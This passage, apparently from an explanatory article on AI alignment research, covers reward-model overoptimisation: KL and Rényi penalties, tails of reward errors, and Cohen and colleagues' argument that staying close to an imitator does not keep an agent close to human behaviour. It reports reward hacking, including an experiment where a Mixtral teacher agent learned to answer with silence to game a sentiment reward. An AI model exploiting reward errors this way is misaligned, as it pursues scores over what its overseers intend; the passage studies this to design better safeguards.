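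The KL divergence rose sharply in that run. Exploiting a repeatable error takes a large change in behaviour, while exploiting rare jackpots does not, so a KL limit and CVaR can complement each other. In the example, jackpots raise CVaR at 5% only if they occur in more than 95% of answers, which takes a KL divergence of about 26. A KL limit of 20 would prevent this, and less frequent jackpots would not raise CVaR. But if the reference policy already makes the exploitable error once in 10,000 answers, a divergence of about 8.5 is enough to pass the 95% threshold, and a limit of 20 would not stop the agent.

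### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, Starling, with 7 billion. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 answers from a chat model. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, and therefore light-tailed, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous.

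Because sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, the researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that output the highest-scoring sequence they found 1% of the time would gain only 0.026 points at a KL divergence of 13.35. Selecting high-scoring ordinary answers would gain far more at the same divergence. However, the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and a light-tailed score is evidence of a light-tailed error, but not proof.

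More recent measurements found similar results for ordinary answers. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that common open reward models often look approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts. To test heavy tails, they had to create them by raising the reward to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping its sign. This preserves the ranking of answers, but at the 8th power a score of 2 becomes 256.

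They then trained a small language model with either a KL penalty or a Rényi penalty. Rényi divergence equals KL at order 1 and $\log(1+\chi^2)$ at order 2, and higher orders respond more strongly to rare events. They used the score from a stronger reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. When the model was trained on the altered rewards, this score rose and then collapsed with the KL penalty, but generally rose and levelled off with Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10.

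Zhang and colleagues used the same penalty weight for every order. Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises, so the higher orders also imposed a stronger penalty, which may explain part of the benefit. Their theorem guarantees a finite proxy gain under a fixed limit on Rényi divergence for tails such as $e^{-\sqrt M}$, but it does not cover the much heavier $1/M^2$ tail.

In a second experiment, they trained a language model to exploit a reward model with 8 billion parameters. Under a KL penalty, the rewards developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, and an outside reward model's score again rose and then fell. At order 4, the tail was weaker and the outside score levelled off. Exploitation can therefore produce extreme scores in a reward model that looks well behaved on ordinary answers. However, the theorem of Kwa and colleagues is about the tail under the reference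 policy, which this experiment did not measure.

Hsu and colleagues estimated the tail of the reward distribution separately for each of 500 prompts and found tails ranging from light to heavy. But they scaled rewards to lie between 0 and 1, so no reward could be arbitrarily large, and by "heavy" they mean that many answers score near the maximum.

Overoptimisation has occurred even when errors in the reward had light tails. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this is because error and true quality are not independent, since outputs with large errors may have features that people dislike. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem to errors among the highest-scoring answers, where reward models cannot reliably distinguish excellent answers from merely great ones. Even small errors of this kind can determine which answers training favours.

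### Staying close to an imitation of people

A KL penalty is also only as good as its reference policy, which for a language model is usually a network trained to imitate human text. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that staying close to an imitator does not guarantee staying close to the people it imitates.

Suppose people never take some action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 0.1% because its data cannot rule the action out. An agent that matches the imitator, and so also takes the action 0.1% of the time, has a KL divergence of zero from the imitator but an infinite KL divergence from the people.

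Their main theorem makes this worse in new situations. It considers an ideal imitator that weighs every computable prediction rule, halving a rule's initial weight for each extra bit in its program:

1. Take any rule that predicts human behaviour well, and an event that has never happened.
2. Write a second rule that predicts the same behaviour until the event, then predicts actions that earn a nearly maximal reward.
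3. If the event and the reward are simple to describe, the second program is only slightly longer. The two rules have made identical predictions so far, so no data can favour the first.
4. The imitator must therefore give the second rule substantial weight. After the event, an agent can follow it at a small total KL cost, whatever people would have done.

If the second program is 20 bits longer, the agent's KL divergence increases by a total of about 14 nats over the rest of its existence. More data helps very little, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

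Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral, an open language model. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and its reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. An empty reply counted as neutral and scored 0.5. With a KL budget of 20 for the whole conversation, the agent used much of the budget early to switch to silence. The student then stayed silent too, and continuing used almost none of the remaining budget. With a budget of 10, the agent also shifted toward silence, with moderate success.

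The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers (a probability of about $e^{-10}$) would repeatedly answer a student with silence. When GPT-3.5 compared conversations, it preferred the original model's teacher to the budget-20 agent 89% of the time. Longer conversations with the same total budget contained at least as large a share of empty replies, so a low average KL divergence per token is not reassuring. Silence also earns reward reliably, so CVaR would probably not discourage it.

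The ideal imitator in the theorem is impossible to compute, and the experiment produced behaviour that was unhelpful but not dangerous. The experiment also did not confirm one step of the argument, that the policies with nearly the highest reward are simple because they are optimal. The objection applies only to adding reward training on top of imitation. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that advanced imitators by themselves would probably not cause human extinction.

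Cohen and colleagues propose using a pessimistic imitator of humans as the reference policy. It keeps a set of plausible models of human behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If one model assigns an action a probability of 5% and another assigns it zero, an equally weighted mixture gives it 2.5%, but the pessimistic imitator gives it zero. No agent with a finite KL divergence from this imitator can take that action. As long as the true human policy is in the set, a KL limit relative to the pessimistic imitator is at least as strict as the same limit relative to the human policy itself.

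The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the agent uses the remaining probability to ask a person for help. When the plausible models disagree completely, it can only ask. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation. An ensemble of imitators might be a start, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on one where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers every relevant possibility.
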